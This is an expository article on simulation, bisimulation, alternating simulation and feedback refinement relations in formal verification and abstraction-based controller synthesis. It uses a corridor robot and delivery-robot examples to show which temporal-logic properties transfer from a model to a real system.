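# Simulation relations and the transfer of safety guarantees to unseen tasks

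## Systems, controllers and tasks

A simulation relation establishes formally that one system can match every move of another. Control theorists use such relations to design controllers for machines that are too complicated to search directly. They build a small finite model of the machine, compute a controller for the model, and then transfer the controller and the proof that it works to the machine. This method, called synthesis, combines designing the controller with checking it. The more common practice is to design a controller first and check it afterwards. Reissig, Weber and Rungger point out in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) that when the check fails, the engineer has to find the fault, adjust the design and check again.

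Such a proof covers one machine with one goal in one place. Robots and other automated agents also encounter goals and places that nobody listed at design time. Determining which part of a proof made for one task still holds for another requires exact definitions of a system, a controller and a task.

### Systems and controllers

Calbert, Banse and colleagues (2024), in *Dionysos.jl*, describe a system by three things: a set X of states, a set U of inputs, and a transition map F. The state is whatever about the machine at one instant bears on what it can do next. The input is the part of its behaviour that a controller can set. If the machine is in state x(k) at step k and receives input u(k), its next state satisfies

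x(k+1) ∈ F(x(k), u(k)).

The map F returns a set of states because the same input in the same state can lead to different next states. The usual reason is a disturbance, such as wind or wheel slip, that the controller does not set. If the disturbance w can take any value in a bounded set W, then F(x, u) is the set of outcomes f(x, u, w) for all w in W. This description assigns no probabilities to the disturbances, so a guarantee must hold whichever values in W occur at each step.

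A robot in a corridor makes a convenient small example. The corridor runs from 0 to 10 metres, the state is the robot's position x, and at each step the robot moves by

x' = x + u + w,

where x' is the next position, u is −1, 0 or +1, and w lies anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2. From 3.0 metres with u = +1, the robot ends up somewhere between 3.8 and 4.2. Leaving the corridor counts as unsafe.

A run is a sequence of states and inputs in which each state is a possible successor of the one before. For example, the positions 3.0, 4.1, 4.9 begin a run under the inputs +1, +1, with disturbances of +0.1 and −0.2. A controller is a rule that assigns to each state one or more of the inputs available there, and the closed loop is the system restricted to those inputs. "Go right below 5 metres and left from 5 metres on" is a controller for the corridor. Its closed loop has infinitely many runs from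 any starting point because the rule fixes the input u but not the disturbance w.

Calbert and colleagues call a controller static if its choice depends only on the current state. Some goals require a controller with memory. For example, a robot that has to collect a parcel at one end of the corridor and deliver it at the other must act differently at 5 metres before and after the pick-up. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) also gives each controller a domain, the set of states where it provides an input. A controller then solves a problem if every run that starts in its domain is acceptable. This restriction is sensible because many problems have starting states from which no controller could succeed.

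### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

A specification is the set of runs that count as acceptable. The closed loop satisfies the specification if all of its runs belong to that set, so one unacceptable run under one sequence of disturbances is enough for failure.

Specifications have two kinds of ingredient. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the distinction into mathematics:

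- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a point of no return, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Never leave the corridor" is one. Once the robot stands at 10.1 metres, the violation is final.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually reach the far end" is one, for however long the robot has stood still, it may yet get there.

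Most useful goals combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their construction takes the smallest safety property that contains the given one, and a liveness property that excludes only the extra runs that this safety property allows. For "stay in the corridor and eventually reach the far end", the safety part is the set of runs that stay inside, and the liveness part excludes those that stay inside but never arrive. The split is useful in practice because the two parts need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof needs some measure of remaining distance that cannot keep shrinking forever.

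Engineers usually write specifications in linear temporal logic, or LTL, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about time as a single method for verifying both sequential and parallel programs. LTL adds temporal operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Two of them are enough here: □, "always", and ◊, "eventually", which means now or at some later step. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, describe in words a typical robot's errand that comes out in symbols as

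◊(A ∧ ◊(B ∨ C)) ∧ □¬D.

In words, the robot is in region A at some moment, is in region B or C at that moment or later, and never touches obstacle D.

Each letter stands for a statement that is true or false of a state, and a separate labelling function specifies the states where it is true. The formula contains no coordinates, so moving region A by two metres changes the set of acceptable runs but not the formula. Sun and Shoukry prefer formulas to the reward functions of reinforcement learning because a reward is hard to get right, and an agent can score well on it without doing what the designer wanted. Some well-defined sets of runs cannot be expressed in LTL. Reissig and colleagues give the example "the output is 1 at every even time step".

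Much simpler specifications already cover a good deal of robotics. Dionysos.jl, the open-source software package that Calbert and colleagues present, supports two. An invariance specification requires the state to stay inside a given set forever. A reach-avoid specification requires the state to reach a target set in finite time and avoid obstacles on the way. Sun and Shoukry define reach-avoid differently, in ways that can matter to a proof. Calbert and colleagues require the robot to avoid obstacles only until it reaches the target, whereas Sun and Shoukry require this up to a fixed horizon of H steps, whether or not the robot has arrived. Sun and Shoukry also require the robot to arrive by step H, and they label that half of their formula "liveness". By Alpern and Schneider's definition it is a safety property, because a run that has not arrived by step H can no longer satisfy it.

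### Three steps from model to controller

Checking every run of the corridor robot is impossible because there are infinitely many positions and disturbances. Abstraction-based synthesis avoids this problem in three steps.

The engineer first builds the finite model, or abstraction, by dividing the state space into finitely many cells, treating each cell as one abstract state, and working out which cells can follow which under each input. The engineer must also translate the specification to the model conservatively. Reissig and colleagues accept an abstract specification only if every concrete run that passes through an acceptable sequence of cells is acceptable too. With cells half a metre wide, an obstacle between 3.2 and 3.4 metres therefore rules out the whole cell from 3.0 to 3.5. A goal region from 8.7 to 9.6 metres shrinks to the one cell wholly inside it, from 9.0 to 9.5.

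The next step is to solve the problem on the model. A computer can do this because there are finitely many cells and inputs. For an invariance specification, it removes the unsafe cells, then keeps removing cells where every input could lead to a removed cell, until there are no more to remove. If cells remain, each has at least one input that keeps the system among them, and those inputs make up the controller. If none remain, no controller exists for the model. For a reach-avoid specification, the computer works backwards from the target, adding cells from which some input is sure to lead into the cells collected so far. Calbert and colleagues mention graph-search methods such as Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm for this stage.

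The computer has now found a controller defined on cells, which concretization converts into one defined on the robot's positions. In the simplest case, the robot determines which cell it is in and applies the input that the abstract controller lists for that cell. The proof carries over to the robot only if a simulation relation links the two systems. Such a relation pairs positions with cells so that every move of the robot has a counterpart in the model.

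### The corridor as a finite model

The abstraction divides the corridor into 20 cells, each 0.5 metres wide, and treats each cell as one abstract state. Cell 1 runs from 0 to 0.5 metres, cell 2 from 0.5 to 1.0, and so on to cell 20, which ends at 10 and includes that endpoint. A position on the boundary between two cells belongs to the cell on its right.

To fill in the transitions, Reissig and colleagues require that if some position in cell i can move under input u to some position in cell j, then j must be listed among the successors of i under u. The engineer therefore computes the set of positions reachable from the cell and lists every cell that this set touches. For example, cell 7 covers 3.0 to 3.5 metres. With u = 0, the disturbance can shift the robot by up to 0.2 metres either way, so the reachable positions run from 2.8 to 3.7 and touch cells 6, 7 and 8. With u = +1, this interval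 moves one metre to the right, so it runs from 3.8 to 4.7 and touches cells 8, 9 and 10. With u = −1, it runs from 1.8 to 2.7 and touches cells 4, 5 and 6.

Nothing in this calculation depends on the number 7. One metre is exactly two cells, and 0.2 metres is less than one cell, so an input shifts the robot by two cells or none and the disturbance can add or subtract one more. If a is the left edge of cell i, the transitions are these:

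| Input | Reachable positions | Successors of cell i | Cells from which the robot may leave the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | a − 0.2 to a + 0.7 | i−1, i, i+1 | 1, 20 |
| u = +1 | a + 0.8 to a + 1.7 | i+1, i+2, i+3 | 18, 19, 20 |
| u = −1 | a − 1.2 to a − 0.3 | i−3, i−2, i−1 | 1, 2, 3 |

An index below 1 or above 20 stands for a position outside the corridor, which gives the last column.

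The table includes every move the robot can make, but also some it cannot. A robot in the middle of cell 5, at 2.25 metres, is certain to stay in cell 5 if u = 0, yet the table also lists cells 4 and 6 because the robot could drift there from other positions in the cell. These extra possibilities accumulate over several steps. According to the table, two steps with u = 0 may take the robot from cell 5 to cell 6 and then to cell 7. The real robot cannot reach cell 7, which begins at 3.0 metres, because it starts below 2.5 metres and drifts by at most 0.4 metres in two steps.

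These errors are all conservative. A controller that succeeds against every transition in the table also succeeds against the robot's actual moves, which are a smaller set. But if the search finds no controller for the table, one may still exist for the robot. For that reason, Reissig and colleagues observe that how useful an abstraction is in practice depends on how closely the computed reachable sets fit the true ones.

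### What makes up a task

So far the goal, the corridor and the robot have stayed fixed. Sun and Shoukry let them vary and define a task as a tuple (t, φ, 𝒲, X₀), where t is the robot's dynamics, φ is an LTL formula, 𝒲 is the workspace with its goal regions and obstacles, and X₀ is the set of starting states. Changing any of the four gives a different task.

Their dynamics are probabilistic. For each state and input, t gives a probability distribution over next states, whereas the corridor model gives only a set of possible next states. So they ask for a weaker guarantee, that the robot satisfies φ with at least a chosen probability p from every starting state.

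Sun and Shoukry train a collection of neural networks before the task is settled, without knowing the formula, the workspace or the starting states. They have only an approximation of the dynamics, called the nominal model, which can be a simulator instead of equations. They do know the cost function that the controller should keep low, such as the energy it uses, and the sets of possible states and inputs do not change. At runtime, they estimate the difference between the nominal model and the real robot with Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to data and attaches a variance to each prediction.

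The task is therefore "unseen" only in the sense that it is new to the networks. The method receives the formula, the map and the starting states before it selects the networks that will steer the robot, so it does not have to infer the goal from experience or discover obstacles by running into them. Most people who ask whether a trained agent will behave safely somewhere new would have a more demanding test in mind. A guarantee for tasks that are unseen in this limited sense does not automatically extend to an agent that has to work out its task as it goes.

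In the corridor, a new task might move the goal from the right end to the left, add an obstacle at 3.2 metres, start the robot in cell 20, or replace the floor with a more slippery one on which w can exceed 0.2. In the proof for the old task, the transition table depended only on the dynamics and the choice of cells. The goal, obstacles and starting position mattered only once the search for a controller began.

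## Which relations preserve which properties

The transition table for the corridor lists every move the robot can make and some that it cannot, so only some properties of the table also hold for the robot. Which properties carry over depends on the relation between the two systems and on the form of the property.

Suppose for now that both systems already have a controller, so no inputs remain to be chosen. The controller goes right below 5 metres and left from 5 metres on. Because 5 metres is the boundary between cells 10 and 11, the same rule works for the table, with +1 in cells 1 to 10 and −1 in cells 11 to 20. Systems whose inputs a controller has yet to choose need a stricter relation, the alternating simulation relation.

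### Simulation and bisimulation

The British computer scientist Robin Milner introduced simulation as a way to compare computer programs. decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces a handwritten 1970 memo in which he worked out the idea. Milner observed that programmers often store data in an awkward form for speed but think in terms of a natural one. One example is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with another piece of text. The program handles arrays, but the programmer thinks of strings. Milner wanted to make explicit the link between the real program and "the ideal program that never got written", so that a proof for the ideal program would also cover the real one.

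Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971) defines simulation and gives a technique for proving that one program simulates another. Davide Sangiorgi, a student of Milner's whose history of the subject is quoted on decomposition.al, considers the technique the more important contribution. The prover writes down the pairs of related states and checks each pair separately, without reasoning about a whole run. This makes the proof much easier for a robot with infinitely many endless runs.

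Park's *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences* (1981) gave exact definitions of simulation and its two-way version, bisimulation, for automata, which are abstract machines that read sequences of symbols and accept some of them. The definitions below are for systems like the corridor robot. Such a system has states, transitions between them, and one or more starting states. Each state has a label, which lists the statements that are true there, such as "obstacle" or "goal". The trace of a run is its sequence of labels. Let C be the concrete system and M the model, or abstraction.

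- Trace inclusion holds if every trace of C is also a trace of M.
- M simulates C if there is a set R of pairs (s, t), with s a state of C and t a state of M, that meets three conditions. (1) R pairs every starting state of C with some starting state of M. (2) Paired states have the same label. (3) If (s, t) is in R and C can move from s to s′, then M can move from t to some t′ such that (s′, t′) is in R.
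- R is a bisimulation if it meets these conditions and the reversed pairs (t, s) meet them too, with C and M exchanged.

*Simulation Preorder* (Katoen, 2007) states the three conditions for simulation in this form. In current usage, the system that matches the other's moves simulates it, so the abstraction simulates the robot. Older papers use the verb the other way round. Park wrote that one automaton simulates another when the second can match the first's moves, and in Milner's memo the real program simulates the ideal one.

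In the corridor, R pairs each position with the cell that contains it. Condition 3 holds because the table lists every cell the robot could reach from each cell. Lecture slides from the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms (VCLA, 2012) call this construction existential abstraction and give the general theorem that the resulting model always simulates the original. Condition 2 holds only if all positions in a cell have the same label, so an obstacle that covers part of cell 7 has to count as filling the whole cell.

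### Same traces, different choices

The standard example of two systems that have the same traces but are not bisimilar has only a few states. Delivery robots can illustrate it. Each robot leaves a dock, crosses a hall and enters one of two rooms, where it stays. The first robot can steer in the hall. The second robot's steering locks as it leaves the dock, so its state in the hall is either "locked towards room 1" (hall₁) or "locked towards room 2" (hall₂). A third, faulty robot's steering locks only on some trips, and then always towards room 1.

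| Robot | Moves from the dock | Moves from the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable | to hall | from hall to room 1 or room 2 |
| Locking | to hall₁ or hall₂ | from hall₁ to room 1; from hall₂ to room 2 |
| Faulty | to hall or hall₁ | from hall to room 1 or room 2; from hall₁ to room 1 |

The states hall, hall₁ and hall₂ all have the label "hall", so all three robots have the same two traces. One trace is dock, hall, room 1, and the other is dock, hall, room 2, with the room repeated forever in each.

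The steerable robot simulates the locking one, because R pairs both hall₁ and hall₂ with hall, and the steerable robot can enter any room the locking one can. The locking robot does not simulate the steerable one. A simulation in that direction would have to pair hall with hall₁ or hall₂, but hall₁ cannot match the steerable robot's move to room 2, and hall₂ cannot match its move to room 1. So the two robots are not bisimilar, and trace inclusion does not imply simulation.

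Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar, as the faulty and steerable robots do. The faulty robot simulates the steerable one because it can answer every move by going to hall and never using hall₁. The steerable robot simulates the faulty one by pairing hall₁ with hall. These are two different relations, but bisimulation requires a single relation that works in both directions. If the faulty robot goes to hall₁, the steerable robot has to answer with hall, from where it can enter room 2, and the faulty robot cannot follow from hall₁.

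All these differences come from nondeterminism. Park proved that if one automaton simulates another, it accepts every sequence the other accepts, and that the converse holds when the simulating automaton is deterministic, meaning that its current state and the next symbol determine its next state. If both automata are deterministic, they accept the same sequences exactly when they are bisimilar. The corridor model is nondeterministic with labels such as "free" and "obstacle", because one cell can lead to several cells with the same label. It would be deterministic if each cell had its own label.

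Trace inclusion can hold without a simulation because the right match can depend on the future. When the steerable robot enters the hall, the locking robot would need to know which room comes next. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, study both the forward simulations defined above and backward simulations, which choose the matching states from the end of a run towards its beginning. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, note that a complete method for proving trace inclusion needs both kinds. Engineers still prefer a forward simulation when one exists. On finite systems, a computer can search for a simulation in polynomial time, while the usual method for checking trace inclusion tracks sets of states, whose number can grow exponentially.

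### From the model to the robot and back

If M simulates C and no run of M reaches a state labelled "bad", then no run of C does either. To see why, take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of C.

1. By condition 1, M has a starting state t₀ paired with s₀.
2. If sₖ is paired with tₖ, condition 3 gives a move of M from tₖ to some tₖ₊₁ paired with sₖ₊₁. Repeating this step produces a run t₀, t₁, t₂, … of M.
3. By condition 2, sₖ and tₖ have the same label for every k. No tₖ is bad, so no sₖ is bad.

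In the corridor model, applying +1 in cells 1–10 leads to cells 2–13, and applying −1 in cells 11–20 leads to cells 8–19. With these inputs, no run of the model leaves the corridor, so the robot never leaves it either, for any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

The proof applies to more than safety properties, because the run of M that it constructs has the same trace as the run of C. If every run of M satisfies some condition on its trace, so does every run of C. C therefore inherits all of M's linear-time properties, which are those that can be judged one run at a time, including everything expressible in LTL.

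The claim that some run reaches the goal does not transfer from the table to the robot in this way. With u = 0 throughout, the table has the two-step run from cell 5 to cell 7 that the robot cannot follow, so an engineer relying on the table would wrongly conclude that the robot can reach cell 7 in two steps. If the table had no such run, the engineer could safely conclude that the robot has none either, because any run of the robot to cell 7 would have a matching run in the table.

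Failures on the model need the same caution. If a run of the model hits an obstacle, the controller may be at fault, or the robot may be unable to follow that run.

### All runs and some runs

An LTL formula describes a single run. Branching-time logics can also describe the choices still open at each point of a run. The logic CTL* adds two quantifiers to the temporal operators: ∀, "on all runs from here", and ∃, "on some run from here". One can then write

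∀□(hall → ∃◊ room 2),

which means that whenever the robot is in the hall, it can still get to room 2. The formula is true of the steerable robot and false of the locking and faulty ones. An engineer who forgot to include the steering lock in the state would merge hall₁ and hall₂ into one state and obtain the steerable robot as a model of the locking one. The model is a correct abstraction, and every safety proof made on it is good. Yet someone who used it to check that an operator can redirect the robot from the hall would get the wrong answer.

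The universal fragment of CTL*, called ACTL*, excludes such formulas. It allows only ∀, and "not" only directly in front of basic statements, because "not on all runs" means "on some run", which is ∃. Simulation preserves every formula of this fragment. The argument extends the proof above. If s and t are paired, every run from s has a matching run from t, whose states are paired with those of the original in order. A nested formula that holds at a state of the matching run therefore holds at the corresponding state of the original. Repeating this step from the innermost part of the formula outwards extends the result to the whole formula.

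Trace inclusion is too weak for this. The formula

∀□(hall → (∀◊ room 1 ∨ ∀◊ room 2))

means that the robot's destination is settled once it is in the hall. It belongs to ACTL* and holds for the locking robot but not for the steerable one, although their traces are identical.

The table below lists the properties that carry over from the abstraction to the concrete system, on the assumption that every run continues forever.

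| Relation | Properties that carry over | Example of a property that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Trace inclusion | Linear-time properties, including all of LTL | "Once in the hall, the destination is settled" |
| Simulation of the concrete system by the abstraction | Linear-time properties and all of ACTL* | "From the hall, room 2 is still within reach" |
| Bisimulation | All of CTL*, in both directions | None expressible in CTL* |
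| Trace inclusion up to stuttering (repeated labels count once) | LTL without "next" | "In room 1 at the next step" |
| Stutter bisimulation in which only endless repetition can match endless repetition | CTL* without "next", in both directions | "In room 1 at the next step, on some run" |

Simulation is also no stronger than it needs to be for preserving universal branching-time properties. Two systems satisfy the same ACTL* formulas exactly when each simulates the other. The same is true for ACTL, a simpler part of ACTL* in which each temporal operator comes directly after its quantifier, so no formula in either logic can distinguish the steerable robot from the faulty one. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth used the result for ACTL in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* to merge states that bisimulation would keep apart, which gives smaller models.

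The three conditions that define a simulation refer to labels but not to any formula, so once an engineer has established the relation, it preserves every ACTL* specification that uses the same labels, including specifications nobody had thought of at the time. Universal properties also still hold when a component becomes part of a larger system. Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, used a subset of CTL with this feature to build a method for verifying systems piece by piece. Other components can restrict what a component does but cannot give it new moves, so whatever holds on all its runs in isolation also holds in the larger system. A property such as "it can still reach room 2" may not hold there, because a second robot might block the door.

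### Halting, deadlock and fairness

A simulation relation rules out moves that the model lacks, but it does not require the concrete system to move. Suppose the steerable robot's battery can die in the hall. The dead robot's state has no successor, so condition 3 holds there trivially, and the original model still simulates the robot. Every run of the model ends up in a room, but this property does not transfer, because one run of the robot stops in the hall. Safety properties still transfer. If runs may end, a system that halts before doing anything wrong, such as a robot that never leaves its dock, meets every safety property.

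One common repair is to add a fourth condition, that a concrete state may lack successors only if its partner in the model lacks them too. The other is to treat a halted run as one that repeats its last state forever. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) does this. The dead robot then counts as moving from the hall to the hall. The model has no matching move, so condition 3 fails, and the engineer learns that the model omits the battery.

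Loops in the model cause a different problem. Suppose the corridor's cells were 2 metres wide instead of half a metre. Under the input +1, a robot between 2 and 4 metres ends up between 2.8 and 5.2 metres, so the cell is one of its own successors. The model now has a run that stays in this cell forever, so "eventually reach the far end" fails on the model, although the real robot advances at least 0.8 metres per step and leaves the cell within three steps.

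A usual remedy is a fairness assumption, which excludes certain infinite runs of the model, in this case those that stay in one cell forever under +1. The liveness property can then be proved on the model, but the proof covers the robot only if every run of the robot satisfies the assumption. On the normal floor every run does, because of the minimum advance of 0.8 metres. On ice, where w might reach −1, the robot could spin its wheels in place indefinitely, and the proof would not cover it. The fairness assumption is therefore a claim about the robot's dynamics that must be proved separately.

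Park addressed a version of this problem in 1981 for automata that accept or reject an infinite run according to the set of states it visits infinitely often. The three ordinary conditions do not constrain such sets, so Park added a fourth, which requires that if an automaton can cycle through an accepting set of states, the matching cycle in its partner must also be accepting. With this condition, simulation again implies inclusion of the accepted sequences. However, there can now be a simulation from M₁ to M₂ and another from M₂ to M₃ but none from M₁ to M₃, which Park listed as an unresolved problem. An engineer who stacks one abstraction on another can still transfer the guarantee, because inclusion is transitive, but may not find a single relation that proves it directly.

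### Steps that the model leaves out

Many models skip intermediate steps. A floor plan has one transition from the hall to room 1, while the robot's computer issues hundreds of small motor commands on the way. Stuttering versions of the relations allow for this by letting a step of the robot match no step of the model, provided that nothing visible changes. Properties that use the operator "next" may then not be preserved, because one step of the model can correspond to many steps of the robot. Most robot specifications need only "always", "eventually" and "until".

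Liveness again may not be preserved, since a system might stutter forever. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) give an example in which two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) each add a number to a shared counter. In the abstract version, an addition is one indivisible step, so both threads always finish. In the implementation, a thread reads the counter, then writes the new value only if nothing has interfered since the read, and otherwise tries again. With the algorithm Derrick and colleagues chose for these instructions, a read by one thread is enough to make the other's write fail. The scheduler (the part of the system that determines which thread runs next) can alternate the threads so that neither ever succeeds.

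The abstract counter simulates the implementation, even though the implementation can run forever without a successful write. Reads and failed writes are internal steps, so each matches an empty step of the abstract counter, and the relation holds throughout such a run. Step-by-step matching therefore does not distinguish a slow implementation from a stuck one.

Derrick and colleagues propose a repair that resembles an ordinary liveness proof. They require an order on the concrete states that has no infinite descending sequence, and every concrete step that matches an empty abstract step must lead to a lower state. Stuttering must then end. For the robot in the 2-metre cell, states could be ordered by the most steps it could still need to leave the cell. No such order exists for the counter. Dongol and colleagues later showed that the requirement is stricter than necessary, because it also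 rejects implementations whose abstract version can itself run forever without responding. Their weaker condition requires the descent only where the abstract system has no endless internal run.

### Properties that compare runs

Some requirements concern a system's whole set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call them hyperproperties. An ordinary specification, or trace property, is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each treated as a set of runs. Whether one run is acceptable can therefore depend on which others exist. For example, removing the fast runs from a system can make "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" false, because the mean rises even though every remaining run was there before. Removing runs can also make "some run reaches the goal" false.

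Neither trace inclusion nor simulation is enough to preserve secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, with nothing to determine which. The possible outputs are the same whatever h is, so the system satisfies the policy that they must not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs h violates this policy, even though all its runs are also runs of the original. The original can also match each of its moves, so simulation holds too.

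McLean showed in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) that rewriting the secrecy policy as an ordinary trace property cannot solve the problem. McLean considered the requirement that any legal behaviour visible to low-level users be compatible with any legal behaviour of high-level users. A system that allows every possible run satisfies this requirement. If the requirement were a set of acceptable runs, that set would have to contain all runs, and every system would satisfy it. But a system that copies high-level input to low-level output violates it.

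Clarkson and Schneider showed that the hyperproperties that survive the removal of runs are exactly those closed under subsets. If a system satisfies such a hyperproperty, so does any system with only some of its runs. One example is observational determinism, a stricter form of secrecy, which requires any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start to look the same throughout. A violation is a pair of such runs that later differ, and removing runs cannot create one. A finite abstraction nearly always contains runs that the robot lacks, so this is the appropriate kind of secrecy requirement for it.

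Another possible objection is that the original system was never secure. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* cites the computer scientist Bill Roscoe's remark that it would take considerable sophistry to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely. On this view the fault lies with the specification, which left open a choice that an adversary could make. The objection is persuasive for the secret bit, because "0, 1 or h" explicitly permits "always h". It does not apply to the mean response time, because the runs that disappear may be the fast ones even when no adversary is involved.

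In *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, Attiya and Enea (2019) define a relation for shared objects, such as counters, that are used inside larger programs. The relation accounts for an adversary, which is a scheduler that knows everything that has happened so far and resolves all the object's open choices. An implementation strongly observationally refines an abstract object if, for every program and every scheduler of the implementation, some scheduler of the abstract object produces exactly the same set of visible runs. Because the sets are equal, any hyperproperty that holds under every scheduler of the abstract object also holds under every scheduler of the implementation. The secret-bit system fails this standard even before it is refined, because a scheduler that knows h can choose h every time.

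Attiya and Enea also claimed that ordinary forward simulation is equivalent to this relation, which would have made the relation easy to check. The claim holds only for finite runs. Dongol and colleagues point out that all hyperproperties for finite runs are safety hyperproperties, and that the two threads that never finish are a counterexample when infinite runs are included. Adding their weaker progress condition makes forward simulation necessary and sufficient for the relation.

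Implementations often cannot meet a requirement this strong. For shared objects whose abstract operations each take a single step, the corresponding condition is strong linearizability, which requires that the order in which operations take effect can be fixed as the run unfolds, without later revision. Strong linearizability makes it possible to reason about hyperproperties, but *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications* (Lahav, 2025) describes it as rarely achievable.

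## Relations that carry a controller over

In the comparisons so far, both systems already had a controller. In synthesis, the engineer first relates the robot to the model and only then looks for a controller, so the relation has to hold before anyone knows which inputs the controller will use. The relation must also distinguish the choice of input, which the controller makes, from the outcome, which the disturbance determines. Ordinary simulation treats the two alike.

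Two delivery robots illustrate the difference. The steerable robot has two inputs in the hall, "left", which takes it to room 1, and "right", which takes it to room 2. The drifting robot has only one input there, "forward", and a draught determines which room it enters. Ordinary simulation compares moves and ignores inputs. Both robots can move from the dock to the hall and from the hall to either room, so they are bisimilar. The rule "go left in the hall" guarantees that the steerable robot reaches room 1, but no rule can guarantee this for the drifting robot. A controller designed to reach room 1 using the steerable robot as a model would therefore not work on the drifting robot, even though the bisimulation is valid.

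### Alternating simulation

The standard remedy is a relation that Alur, Henzinger, Kupferman and Vardi introduced in 1998. They proved that it is enough to turn any controller for the abstraction into a valid controller for the concrete system, according to *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024).

Let R pair states s of the concrete system with states t of the abstraction. An input is available in a state if it leads to at least one next state. R is an alternating simulation relation if every pair (s, t) in R meets this condition:

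For every abstract input v available at t, there is a concrete input u available at s such that, for every outcome s′ of u at s, there is an outcome t′ of v at t with (s′, t′) in R.

The condition alternates "for every" and "there is", so it can be read as the rules of a game in which an opponent tries to break the relation and a prover tries to keep it.

1. The opponent picks an abstract input v.
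2. The prover answers with a concrete input u.
3. The opponent picks an outcome s′ of u, in the role of the disturbance.
4. The prover answers with an outcome t′ of v that R pairs with s′.

The next round starts from (s′, t′), and the relation holds if the prover always has an answer. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur et al.) uses the same kind of game for a single system, to determine whether the system can make its own choices so that a property holds whatever the environment chooses.

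The prover loses if the steerable robot is the model and the drifting robot is the concrete system. The opponent picks "left", the prover can only answer "forward", and the opponent sends the robot to room 2, which is not an outcome of "left". The prover wins if the roles are swapped. The opponent must then pick "forward", the prover answers "left", and the robot enters room 1, which is one of the outcomes of "forward". A model may therefore understate what the controller can do and overstate what the disturbance can do, but not the reverse.

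Alternating simulation is somewhat stricter than controller transfer requires. Alternating-trace containment is weaker, requiring only that each controller for the model have a counterpart for the concrete system that produces no new traces. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (2019) notes that the two requirements coincide for deterministic systems, as ordinary simulation and trace inclusion do. For finite systems, checking alternating simulation takes polynomial time, while the known bound for checking alternating-trace containment is doubly exponential.

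### Two costs of concretization

An alternating simulation relation guarantees that a concrete controller exists, but that controller can be cumbersome. As Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024) describe in *Memoryless concretization relation*, it stores a current abstract state t. At each step, the abstract controller picks an input v for t, and an interface function uses the robot's exact state s to translate v into a concrete input u. After the robot moves to s′, the concrete controller looks up the outcomes of v at t and selects one that R pairs with s′ as the new t.

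The controller thus has to run the abstraction alongside the robot. Reissig and colleagues note that an abstraction can have millions of states and billions of transitions, which often makes such a controller impractical to build. They give two small examples to show that the relation itself causes this difficulty, so no cleverer concretization can avoid it. The states and inputs in the examples are identified only by number, but both examples are easy to picture as robots.

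In one example, a robot stands to the left of its charging dock, to the right of it, or on it. On the left, the input "right" brings it to the dock, and "left" pushes it against a wall, so it stays where it is. On the right, the two inputs have the opposite effects. A docked robot stays docked. The abstraction has two states, "docked" and "undocked", with two inputs, "dock" and "wait", available in the undocked state. The relation between the robot and the abstraction is an alternating simulation because the prover can answer "dock" with "right" or "left", depending on the side.

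Now suppose the concrete controller's only information is that the robot is undocked. It must allow the same inputs on both sides, and whichever input it allows first will leave the robot against the wall on one side. In the abstraction, "dock" always leads to "docked", so the robot has a run that the abstraction cannot match. Memory does not help, because the mismatch occurs at the first step. The controller needs the exact state, but real sensors often supply only a rounded one.

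In the other example, a robot shuttles between two ends, A and B, through a middle position. From either end it moves to the middle, and from there one input takes it to A and the other to B. The abstraction has two copies of the middle, "coming from A" and "coming from B", and R pairs the real middle with both. An abstract controller without memory can make the robot shuttle by sending it to B in the copy "coming from A" and to A in the copy "coming from B".

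A concrete controller without memory cannot reproduce this, even if it knows the exact state. It must allow the same inputs whenever the robot is in the middle. If it allows the input that leads to A, the robot can go from A to the middle and back to A, which never happens in the abstraction under its controller. If it allows the input that leads to B, the robot can likewise go from B to the middle and back to B. The abstract controller needs no memory because the abstraction records where the robot came from, which the concrete state does not.

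Choosing bisimulation would not avoid these drawbacks. Reissig and colleagues note that in both examples R is also an approximate bisimulation, which allows related states to differ by a fixed amount.

### Feedback refinement relations

Reissig and colleagues removed both costs by making the relation stricter. R is a feedback refinement relation if it pairs every concrete state with at least one abstract state and every pair (s, t) meets two conditions:

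- Input condition: every input available at t is also available at s.
- Outcome condition: for every such input u and every outcome s′ of u at s, every abstract state that R pairs with s′ is an outcome of u at t.

This relation requires both systems to use the same input, whereas alternating simulation lets the concrete input differ from the abstract one. The controller therefore does not have to translate inputs or know the exact state. The relation also requires every abstract state paired with s′ to be an outcome, not just one as in alternating simulation, so the controller does not have to store which of them the abstraction would have reached.

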